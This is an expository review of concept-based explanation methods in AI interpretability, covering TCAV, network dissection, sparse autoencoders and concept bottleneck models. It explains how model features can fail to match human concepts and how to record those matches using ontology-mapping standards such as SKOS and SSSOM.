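# Concept-based explanation when human concepts and model features do not match

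## Human concepts, model features and how they can fail to match

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods that describe what an AI model computes in terms of concepts people already have. It belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Earlier methods for image models highlighted the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. Concept-based methods also name what the model responds to in those parts, and the same name can apply to thousands of other pictures.

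A model that sorts photographs of birds into species passes pixel values through layers of arithmetic and outputs a species name. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. A concept-based explanation of one answer might be that the model chose this species because the bird has a striped belly. A birdwatcher can check the photograph for stripes and ask what the model would have answered if the belly had been plain. Both checks assume that something in the activations tracks striped bellies and that the answer depends on it. The activations often do track striped bellies, but only roughly.

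In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) report that this field most often uses *concept* to mean a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear". In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) avoids the old dispute over what concepts are and describes what they do. On this account, a concept separates cases where it applies from cases where it does not, and having a concept gives a person an ability. A child who has grasped addition, for example, can add numbers she has not met before. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time; a century ago it did not include "smartphone".

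An explanation uses a fixed set of such concepts, called its *concept vocabulary*. For bird photographs, researchers usually take this vocabulary from the CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) dataset. The list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes "dagger beak" and "notched tail". Its entries for breast pattern are "solid", "striped" and "multi-colored", so a spotted breast has no entry of its own.

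A *feature* is a unit inside the model, usually a direction in its activations. If a layer produces *r* numbers, they fix a point in *r*-dimensional space. A direction gives each of the *r* numbers a weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the feature is present for a given input. (Elsewhere in machine learning "feature" often means a property of the input, such as its colour.)

### Searching a finished model for concepts

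One way to explain a model is to examine its internals without changing it. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, does this for a concept the user chooses, such as striped bellies. The user runs pictures with and without striped bellies through the classifier, stores the activations of a layer and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. If adding a little of it to a picture's activations changes the prediction, the concept matters to that prediction. One weakness, which Freiesleben points out, is that the example pictures define the concept. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, a vector meant to represent basketballs may represent orange instead.

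Researchers can also start from a single artificial neuron and look for a concept that fits it. In network dissection, a method David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, the user compares the image regions where a neuron responds most strongly with regions that people have outlined and named. The score is the area the two share, divided by the total area they cover together. Freiesleben reviewed the published figures and found that even the best showcased neurons scored at most 30 percent, while 4 percent was enough for a neuron to receive a label. The label names the best match among the available concepts, so it can still fit the neuron poorly.

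Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the features first and leave the naming for afterwards. An SAE is a second, smaller network whose only job is to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$s(\mathbf{a}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = s(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{D}.$$

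The vector **a** holds the *r* activations. The encoder multiplies it by a learned matrix **W**, adds a learned offset **b**, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU step). This yields *k* feature strengths. Each of the *k* rows of **D** is a direction in activation space, and the decoder adds these rows together, each multiplied by its strength. For one bird photograph the result might be 2.1 times direction 407 plus 0.8 times direction 15, with every other strength at zero. Training pushes the rebuilt vector **â** towards **a** and at the same time penalises large or numerous strengths, for instance by minimising

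$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j s_j(\mathbf{a}),$$

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The dictionary is usually much bigger than the layer. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, worked with SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 that hold some 32,000 features per layer, eight times the layer's own width.

This training does not use human concepts. The labels usually come from another language model, which reads passages on which the feature was active, writes a short description, and then uses that description to predict the feature's activity on further passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The features themselves also depend on researchers' choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*,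 point out that using an SAE assumes that features are linear and only occasionally active. Small changes in sparsity or dictionary size can also produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, trace this to the mathematics of dictionary learning, which allows many dictionaries to fit the same data.

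### Building the model around named concepts

The other route fixes the vocabulary before training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a concept bottleneck model (CBM) as a composition

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The first part, *g*, turns the picture *x* into one score per concept. The second part, *f*, predicts the species *ŷ* from those scores alone. In the bird experiment, *g* produced 112 scores and *f* chose among 200 species. When both parts were trained together, the model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds and got 3.1 percent of the concept labels wrong. An ordinary network of the same kind misclassified 17.5 percent of the birds. A user who sees that the belly is plain can overwrite the score for "striped belly" and get a new prediction, which TCAV and labelled neurons do not readily allow.

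Rocchi and colleagues argue that CBMs and SAEs have the same geometry, since each picks a set of directions in activation space. A CBM picks them using human labels, while an SAE picks them to give a sparse reconstruction. The two methods fail differently. An SAE searches a model that is already trained, and may not find a concept because the model never learned it. A CBM always has a slot labelled "striped belly", but that slot may encode something else.

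### What people have and what models have

Let *H* be the set of concepts that people have and *M* the set that a model uses. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three groups: concepts that people and the model share (*H* ∩ *M*), concepts that only people have (*H* − *M*), and concepts that only the model has (*M* − *H*).

Koh and colleagues provide some evidence of human concepts that a model lacks. When they used linear probes to read the 112 bird attributes from an ordinary network, the error was 9.3 percent, about three times that of the CBMs. Either the network made little use of some attributes, or it stored them in a form that a linear probe could not recover. Schut and colleagues studied the reverse case, model concepts that humans lack (*M* − *H*), in AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess by playing against itself. They extracted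 patterns absent from human games, and four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. This suggests that people can learn part of *M* − *H*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "alien concepts" only for any concepts in *M* − *H* that cannot be translated into human terms. The existence of important concepts of this kind remains a conjecture.

A vocabulary is much smaller than *H*. For example, people understand "spotted breast", but the list of bird attributes has no entry for a feature that represents it. A feature's failure to match the vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that people can't understand it.

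The picture of two overlapping sets also overstates the overlap. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that even seemingly shared concepts will differ on close inspection. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model that OpenAI described in 2017 because its activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of texts. The correlation shows that the neuron overlaps with the human concept, but what else it tracks remains unknown. Hewitt and colleagues would give such units new names. Asking whether a concept is "in" the model is too coarse, and the next step is to ask on which cases the concept and the model feature agree.

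### Five ways a feature can relate to a concept

*C* is the set of cases to which a concept applies, and *F* is the set of cases on which a feature is active, given some cutoff for "active". Precision is the share of *F* that lies in *C*, and recall is the share of *C* that lies in *F*. "Narrower" and "broader" describe the feature relative to the concept.

| Relation | How the cases line up | Precision, recall | Example for "striped belly" |
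|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | *F* and *C* coincide | high, high | Active on every striped belly and nothing else |
| Narrower match | *F* lies inside *C* | high, low | Active on the striped bellies of one species |
| Broader match | *C* lies inside *F* | low, high | Active on striped bellies, wings and tails |
| Overlapping match | Some shared cases, and some on each side alone | partial, partial | Active on bold stripes anywhere on the bird, silent on faint ones |
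| No match | No shared cases beyond chance | chance level | Active on blurred backgrounds |

Real features show every kind of imperfect match. *CHiQPM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, notes that many models that compare images with learned prototypes detect "red eye of Bronzed Cowbird" where a person would want "red eye". Such a narrow match is easy to overlook because people tend to judge a feature by the inputs that activate it most, which test its precision but don't include the cases it misses. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) documents one form of this problem in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Some features look clean on their top examples but stop activating when the same text is reworded, and rare features are affected most.

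Ronge and colleagues found a broader match in layer 29 of Llama 3.1, where a feature labelled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff" and so also to "coffin". Another coffee feature, in layer 18, matched the concept far better. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed terms such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded just as readily to a photographer's exposure settings. If the word itself activates the feature, as their test passage suggests, it would not respond to a warning about asbestos that doesn't contain the word "exposure", and the match is overlapping.

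All five relations compare the cases where a concept and a feature apply, so a feature that coincides with "striped belly" on every photograph could still have no effect on the prediction. Freiesleben says that a part of a model represents a concept only if removing or altering that part also changes the concept's role in the prediction. In a follow-up to network dissection, removing labelled units reduced performance on the related classes by only about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case.

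### Why mismatch is to be expected

People and models do not learn from the same material. A birdwatcher has seen birds turn round, moult and fly off, while a bird classifier has only still photographs and a table of labels. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. A photograph can therefore be labelled "striped belly" even when a branch hides the belly. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the voted labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82 percent of image-concept pairs.

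The training objective also matters, because it rewards any cue that predicts the answer. To tell sweaters from shoes, a network can rely on overall shape, laces, a knitted texture so fine that people ignore it, or the backgrounds that happen to appear with each in the data. Freiesleben concludes from work on adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that flip a model's answer) that networks do rely on such textures, and that many of them are reliable cues. He speculates that concepts people lack are more useful for prediction than those they have.

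Human categories serve human needs. Lee and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs, which people can classify as pets or by zoological family. Classifying them as pets makes it easier to infer that a human is nearby. They also show a hierarchy of classes recovered from an image network, in which visually similar backgrounds bring together classes that a dictionary organized by zoology keeps apart. People also have limited memory and attention and use a modest number of words, whereas the largest SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, and the company thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger.

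Under one hypothesis, capable systems converge on similar abstractions, including human ones, and larger models will close most of the gap between human concepts and model features on their own. Hewitt and colleagues instead expect superhuman systems to widen the gap, but they assume rather than measure the difference between human and machine concepts. Freiesleben's evidence supports both views, since networks that transfer well to new tasks must have learned something general. None of this establishes how large the mismatch is in a given model, so anyone who labels a feature with a human concept has to show that the label fits.

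### What a label at face value can cost

An auditor who reads "striped belly: 0.94" relies on two conditions that *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sets out as premises of interpretability: each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, and the concept values must determine the output. High concept accuracy does not guarantee the first condition. When concept labels are set by vote for each species, a model that recognises the species can get every concept right by looking up that species' labels, without using any evidence from the belly.

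Saralajew and colleagues tested which part of the photograph each concept score came from, using a model that computes each score from a single small patch. With voted labels, the scores for head concepts peaked near the head in 80 percent of cases, but the scores for body concepts peaked near the body in only 18 percent. The model mostly used the head instead, because the head identifies the species. Training on the per-photograph labels changed the figures to 59 percent for head concepts and 46 percent for body concepts. They then blurred the relevant body part in pictures for a concept embedding model, a CBM variant that stores a vector for each concept alongside the score. The scores fell by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the predicted species changed in 19.4 percent of cases. A birdwatcher who inspects the belly and corrects such a score is changing a number that the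 rest of the model uses as a clue to the species. Saralajew and colleagues did not measure the effect of corrections, but a correction is meaningful only if the score depends on the body part it describes, and here it hardly did.

Researchers hope to make language models safer by finding the feature for a dangerous topic and suppressing it. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the layer-29 coffee feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". Suppressing a feature that is broader than the dangerous topic also affects harmless text, while suppressing a narrower one lets some dangerous text through. Their cases are hand-picked, and other features they tried, such as one for grief and regret, matched their labels. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are unacceptable in a safety tool.

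In science, a wrong label can be mistaken for a discovery. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this risk in a library of more than 33,000 concepts named by a language model. The model can give a confident, plausible name to words that merely tend to occur together, and a second model may accept the name on the same evidence, although no person would recognise a concept there. The paper therefore checks the names against labels that people wrote independently. The opposite error, missing a model concept that people don't already have, is harder to notice. Analysts who studied AlphaZero's games by hand found patterns they could already describe, such as its tendency to advance pawns on the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that this approach interprets *M* in terms of *H*, and so limits what anyone can find to the overlap.

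## Choosing the human vocabulary and the model units to compare

Mapping a model's features onto human concepts starts with choosing which concepts and which model units to compare. A different set of labelled images or an SAE of a different size can produce a different map of the same model.

### The pictures behind the concepts

Network dissection and TCAV both rely on a *probe dataset*, a collection of pictures in which people have marked the concepts. Few training sets have concept labels, so the probe dataset is usually different from the model's training set.

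Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of concept dataset matters. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with the ADE20k dataset and once with Pascal. Their simplest method fits a linear formula that predicts the network's answer from the concepts present in a picture. The concepts that weighed most for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal.

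Network dissection was no more consistent. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on which of the two datasets it used. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one and "horse" with the other. Most of these neurons don't seem to respond to both concepts, because when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well the other dataset's label fitted, the score was usually below the 4 percent that network dissection requires.

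Ramaswamy and colleagues computed TCAV vectors for 32 concepts that were common enough in both Pascal and ADE20k. Most vectors identified their concept well within their own dataset, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Many directions in a large layer can separate rocks from everything else, so both "rock" vectors may be right, but they are not interchangeable. The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets contain different mixes of pictures. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal and 0.5 percent of ADE20k. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but acknowledge that few are available.

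### Which concepts, and how many

Explaining the label "bathroom" by the presence of a bathtub makes sense only if the network can recognise bathtubs at least as readily as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear models to read concepts from an image network's activations and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how rare each concept or class was. The median score was 7.6 percent for concepts and 37.5 percent for scene classes. The gap was wider on the CUB bird data, with 2.3 percent for attributes and 65.9 percent for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3 percent, while the five most important concepts in its explanation scored between 9.6 percent (screen door) and 39.9 percent (toilet).

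The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the explained network was trained on them, while the concepts had only a linear readout. Using a scene network to read out the concepts made no significant difference. A concept that a network barely encodes can still correlate with its outputs, and Ramaswamy and colleagues think that some published explanations report such correlations.

They also asked 125 people to mark which listed concepts appeared in a picture and then guess which of four classes the model had chosen. With 8 concepts, participants found 72 percent of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per picture. With 32 concepts, they found 57 percent and took 46 seconds. Participants guessed the model's choice correctly about 64 percent of the time with either number, barely better than the 60 percent for people who saw only example pictures. When asked how many concepts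 they would like, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 percent chose 64.

Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, whereas network dissection uses about 1,200. Their limit applies to the number of concepts a person has to read in one explanation, so the vocabulary can be far larger if each explanation uses only a few of its terms.

### When a model applies the labels

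Hand-labelled pictures are expensive, and they limit the vocabulary to the concepts the annotators marked. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type any list of concepts. A segmentation model that can outline objects from a text description marks each concept in the pictures. The method then searches for the combination of up to three concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "and not", whose outlines best overlap with the regions where a neuron is active.

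To see what the switch changes, they explained 512 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with human outlines and once with the model's. They split each neuron's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. From the weakest range to the strongest, the two versions shared 86, 91, 82, 70 and 56 percent of their labels. Network dissection relies on the strongest range, where 44 percent of the labels changed. The overlap scores in that range were about equally low, 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the model's, so they give little reason to prefer either set of labels.

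Some of the new labels were wrong, such as when the segmentation model labeled upright tanks as arcade machines. More often, the two versions named nearly the same thing at different levels of detail, such as "CD player" and "video player". La Rosa and Gilpin tried to reconcile such pairs by using WordNet, an ontology of English words, to find a broader term that covers both. These differences in detail affected 12 percent of all concepts, and WordNet could unify only 4 percent. The other 8 percent were pairs such as "mountain" and "hill", which appeared together in more than three-quarters of the pictures that activated the neuron. WordNet also had no usable broader term for "cushion" and "pillow". Another 36 percent of the concepts differed for other reasons, often because the pictures shared a visual pattern that the list had no word for.

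A concept list that suits one model can be useless for another. La Rosa and Gilpin explained a bird classifier using ADE20k, a dataset of scenes such as rooms and streets, and some of the classifier's neurons were labelled "pool table" and "car". A hundred people rated the relevance of these explanations at 1.5 out of 5 on average. Explanations based on bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts averaged 4.3.

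The user can also add a missing term and run the search again. One neuron in the scene classifier had the label "trade name" until La Rosa and Gilpin added terms for shops and shop windows, which fitted better. They argue that this is safe because the search drops any new term that fits worse than the old ones. But with more candidates, the search will also find more terms that fit by chance, so an extended list needs testing on pictures other than those that prompted the additions.

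### Neurons, directions and SAE features

Neurons are the obvious model units to compare with human concepts because finding them takes no extra training, but few have a single meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Any single label would at best overlap with what activates this neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions in its activation space.

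A direction combines many neurons and can avoid this problem. With TCAV, the user picks the concept first, so any faults in the probe dataset carry over to the direction. SAEs learn features without labels. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and researchers hoped that a big enough dictionary would reveal the model's true units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists posit to explain what they observe. An SAE's features can match concepts poorly in several ways, even when the model itself represents the concepts cleanly.

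### Splitting, absorption and composition

*Feature splitting* occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two features for words that begin with L in Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. Each covers only part of "starts with L", but together they fit it well. To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues add features one at a time to a simple classifier and count a split when an added feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. A map that allows only one feature per concept would record two poor matches for "starts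 with L" and miss the good match that comes from combining them.

*Feature absorption* is harder to spot. In the same model, a feature that seems to mean "starts with S" is active on most words that start with S but not on "short". A second feature, for the word "short", carries the first-letter information instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the second feature, switching that feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

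The sparsity penalty causes this. Let **u** be the direction for "starts with S" and **v** the direction for "short", perpendicular and each of length 1. The activations for "short" contain **u** + **v**, and an SAE can rebuild them in two ways:

$$1\cdot\mathbf{u} + 1\cdot\mathbf{v} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Two features are active on the left, and their strengths add up to 2. The single merged feature on the right has strength 1.41. The reconstruction is the same and the penalty is lower, so training favours the merged feature. The merger doesn't increase the loss elsewhere, because "short" never occurs without its S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, the more general feature was inactive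 whenever the specific one was present.

Any pair of terms linked by "is a kind of" meets this condition, so a vocabulary taken from an ontology contains many candidates for absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and found it more often in larger or sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption, where the main features are active but supply only part of the signal.

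The kind of match also depends on the SAE's sparsity setting. SAEs with few active features per word tended to give first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to give features with low precision and high recall. In the same model, the matching feature can therefore look narrower than the concept with one SAE and broader with another.

*Composition* merges independent concepts into one feature. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active at a time, which again lowers the penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training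 a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E.

A language model given descriptions of such parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. "Einstein" is also a human concept, so whether the feature counts as a match or as a bundle depends on whether the vocabulary lists people or their attributes.

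*Tree SAE* (2026) checks for composition more simply, by measuring how similar each feature's direction is to that of its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. A high average similarity suggests that several features carry the same information.

### How dictionary size sets the grain

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse carried information that the smaller SAE already had in another form.

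Leask and colleagues compared an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. By their similarity cutoff, 657 of the larger SAE's features had no counterpart in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Someone who mapped only the smaller SAE would wrongly conclude that the model has no representation of that phrase. A much larger SAE would include it, but would also have more split and composite features. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and suggest trying several for the task at hand.

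*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports more hopeful results from SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which turn inputs into lists of numbers for comparison. Larger dictionaries recovered a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small language models and did not test very large SAEs, so both results may hold. Some features could persist at every dictionary size while others split or combine. A match that persists across dictionary sizes is therefore better evidence about the model than one that appears at a single size.

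### What an SAE takes for granted

The design of an SAE also limits which concepts it can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit from the encoder, the part that decides which features are active. Each design restricts the shape of the region of activation space where a feature can be active. A feature can match a concept exactly only if the concept's cases fill a region of that shape.

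| SAE design | How it limits active features | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative strengths to zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| JumpReLU | Sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number, *k*, of the strongest | Concepts differ by angle, and all need the same number of dimensions |
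| SpaDE | Compares the input with stored prototypes by distance | Cases of a concept lie close together |

Hindupur and colleagues checked the table on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features matched a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the others, but reached an F1 of at most 0.5 when it lay between them. In another test, the clusters needed between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variation only when *k* exceeded the number it needed. SpaDE, which they designed, handled both tests well. They do not present it as the best design in general, and warn that it can produce overly specialised features. Their tests used concepts that exclude each other, whereas concepts such as "striped belly" and "notched tail" can occur together.

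Rocchi and colleagues propose using a CBM as a partial reference for choosing among the many possible dictionaries. They prefer an SAE that can reconstruct the CBM's concept directions by adding together a few features with positive weights. This is a reasonable check that expected concepts are present, but it also selects the units for their agreement with human concepts, so we learn little about the model from a high match rate on the same concepts afterwards.

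### Groups of features

All the SAE designs in the table give each feature a single direction, but some concepts don't fit on one. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. The model's output depends on these shapes. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly.

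The SAEs trained on this model split such shapes into overlapping pieces. Most of them represented calendar years with some features for the final digit, which were active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Someone looking for "1987" might find one feature for years that end in 7 and another for the 1980s. Each feature also covers other years, so only the group represents 1987.

To find the groups, earlier work clustered features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together, using a model from physics called the Ising model. It sets *s*ᵢ to +1 when feature *i* is active and −1 when it is not, and gives each pattern of activity a probability whose logarithm is

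$$\log p(\mathbf{s}) = \text{constant} + \sum_i b_i\,s_i + \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} c_{ij}\,s_i\,s_j.$$

The number *b*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. The coupling *c*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly features *i* and *j* are associated after accounting for all the others. It is positive for features that reconstruct a shape together and negative for features that are active on different parts of it. Two features with a strong coupling of either sign go in the same group.

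In a test on colours, days and temperature, with only three features per group, these couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity both separated the groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. When run without labels, the method also found an unexpected group that tracks how imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping a workaround, because features that serve several concepts blur the boundaries between groups.

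### Choices to state with a map

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) asks researchers to define the space of possible concepts openly, along with their assumptions about how concepts give rise to activations. For a map between features and a human vocabulary, the makers should state:

- the source and version of the concept list, and any terms they added or removed after looking at the features;
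- the probe dataset, how often each concept occurs in it, and how it differs from the training data;
- who or what applied the labels, for example single annotators, a majority vote or a segmentation model;
- how well a simple classifier can read each concept from the same layer, since a concept may be present there even if no single feature matches it;
- the layer and the kind of unit and, for an SAE, its design, dictionary size, reconstruction error and average number of active features;
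- the cutoff above which a feature counts as active;
- whether several features may jointly match one concept, and how the makers formed the groups;
- which other vocabularies, probe datasets and dictionary sizes they tried, and which matches survived the change.

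## Recording the kind of match with methods from biomedical ontology mapping

After choosing a vocabulary and a set of features, a mapper needs to record how the feature and the concept in each match relate. People who work with medical vocabularies have long kept such records because those vocabularies divide the same diseases, drugs and body parts differently. *Validation Rules for Assessing and Improving SKOS Mapping Quality* (Sun, De Roo and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital that records diagnoses in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, but must report adverse drug reactions in another vocabulary, MedDRA. Somebody has to decide which MedDRA term corresponds to each ICD-10 code. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues, 2022) reports that people often record such matches in a two-column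 table, which pairs terms without showing whether they mean the same thing.

### Five relations and their direction

The Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a web standard for vocabularies, offers names for the missing relation. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five ways to link a term A in one vocabulary to a term B in another:

- *exactMatch*: A and B are almost certainly interchangeable across a wide range of search tasks;
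- *closeMatch*: A and B are similar enough to be interchangeable in some search tasks;
- *broadMatch*: B is broader than A;
- *narrowMatch*: B is narrower than A;
- *relatedMatch*: A and B are associated, but neither contains the other.

The direction of broadMatch and narrowMatch is easy to get wrong, because "broad" and "narrow" describe the second term. For example, a feature that is active only on the striped bellies of one species is narrower than the concept "striped belly", so the correct relation from the feature to the concept is broadMatch.

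| Feature compared with concept | SKOS relation, feature first |
|---|---|
| Exact match | exactMatch |
| Narrower match | broadMatch |
| Broader match | narrowMatch |
| Overlapping match | No precise equivalent |
| No match | None |

The two remaining SKOS relations, closeMatch and relatedMatch, do not fit an overlapping match well. closeMatch implies that people can swap the two terms for some purposes, and relatedMatch is broad enough to also cover a disease and the organ it affects. A mapper can define an extra relation, such as "overlaps", and publish its meaning with the map.

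ExactMatch is also weaker than it sounds, since it concerns how people can use two terms. The ontology language OWL has a stricter relation, equivalentClass, for two classes with the same members. W3C advises against using OWL's relations to link SKOS vocabularies because they can have unwanted logical consequences. For example, if someone uses OWL to declare that "love" in one vocabulary is the same thing as "adoration" in another, the two become one term with two preferred names, which SKOS forbids.

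### What a mapping record contains

SSSOM, the format that Matentzoglu and colleagues propose, is a table with one row per mapping. The sample map in the SSSOM documentation links a company's food list to the ontology FoodOn. It records "gala" as an exactMatch to "Gala apple (whole)" and "braeburn" as a broadMatch to "apple (whole)". Both rows have a confidence of 1.0. Confidence is the probability that the stated relation is correct, so a mapper can be certain of a broadMatch even though the two terms differ in breadth. Separate fields hold a similarity score and the name of the measure used to compute it. People who label features often publish a single score, which readers can easily mistake for confidence in the label.

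Every row must also have a justification, such as manual curation, matching names or logical reasoning. Optional fields identify the author, the reviewer, the software and the version of each vocabulary. The version helps explain missing matches, since the makers of a vocabulary may have added the right term after the mapper searched it.

A missing row could mean that nobody looked for a match, that somebody looked and found none, or that somebody considered a particular pair and rejected it. SSSOM has a value called NoTermFound for an unsuccessful search, which the mapper should enter along with the name of the vocabulary searched. For a rejected pair, a modifier turns "exactMatch" into "not an exactMatch". Matentzoglu and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a user will overlook the modifier column and read a rejected match as an accepted one.

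### From SNOMED CT to ICD-10

SNOMED CT is a detailed vocabulary for patient records, while ICD-10 sorts illnesses and injuries into a smaller number of codes. According to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *ICD-10 Mapping Technical Guide* (2020), SNOMED International, which runs SNOMED CT, developed a map between them with the World Health Organization for uses such as statistics and disease registries. Each row of the map, which SNOMED International calls a map member, links one SNOMED CT concept to at most one ICD-10 code.

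Typhoid fever needs only one row, because SNOMED CT has a concept with that name and ICD-10 has the code A01.0, "Typhoid fever".

In an example from FHIR Chat's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10 extended map* (2019), "Firework burn of skin" maps to both T30.0, for a burn of unspecified degree on an unspecified part of the body, and W39, for the discharge of a firework. Each code is broader than the concept, which lies where the two overlap. Two separate broadMatch rows would be true but would not record that the codes belong together. The SNOMED CT map records this by putting the codes in two numbered groups and requiring one code from each.

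SSSOM has no standard way to record a match to a combination of terms, and maps of model features need one. The Albert Einstein feature that Leask and colleagues decomposed is like the firework burn, because it matches "scientist", "famous" and "German" together. The concept "starts with L" matches two features, one for capital L and one for lowercase, but a word needs to activate only one of them. A record for a group should therefore state whether "and" or "or" joins its members. Optimal transport, a numerical method that can divide a feature among several concepts, does not make this distinction either.

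In a third kind of case, a disease maps to a residual code, which collects whatever the other codes leave out. ICD-10 has no separate code for Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease that often causes hearing loss, or for Zellweger syndrome, a metabolic disorder that is usually fatal in infancy. It puts both under Q87.8, "Other specified congenital malformation syndromes, not elsewhere classified". A hospital can still count the patients, but nobody can recover the diagnosis from the code. The scope of Q87.8 also depends on the rest of the classification. If a new edition gave Alport syndrome its own code, Q87.8 would cover fewer diseases, even though neither disease had changed.

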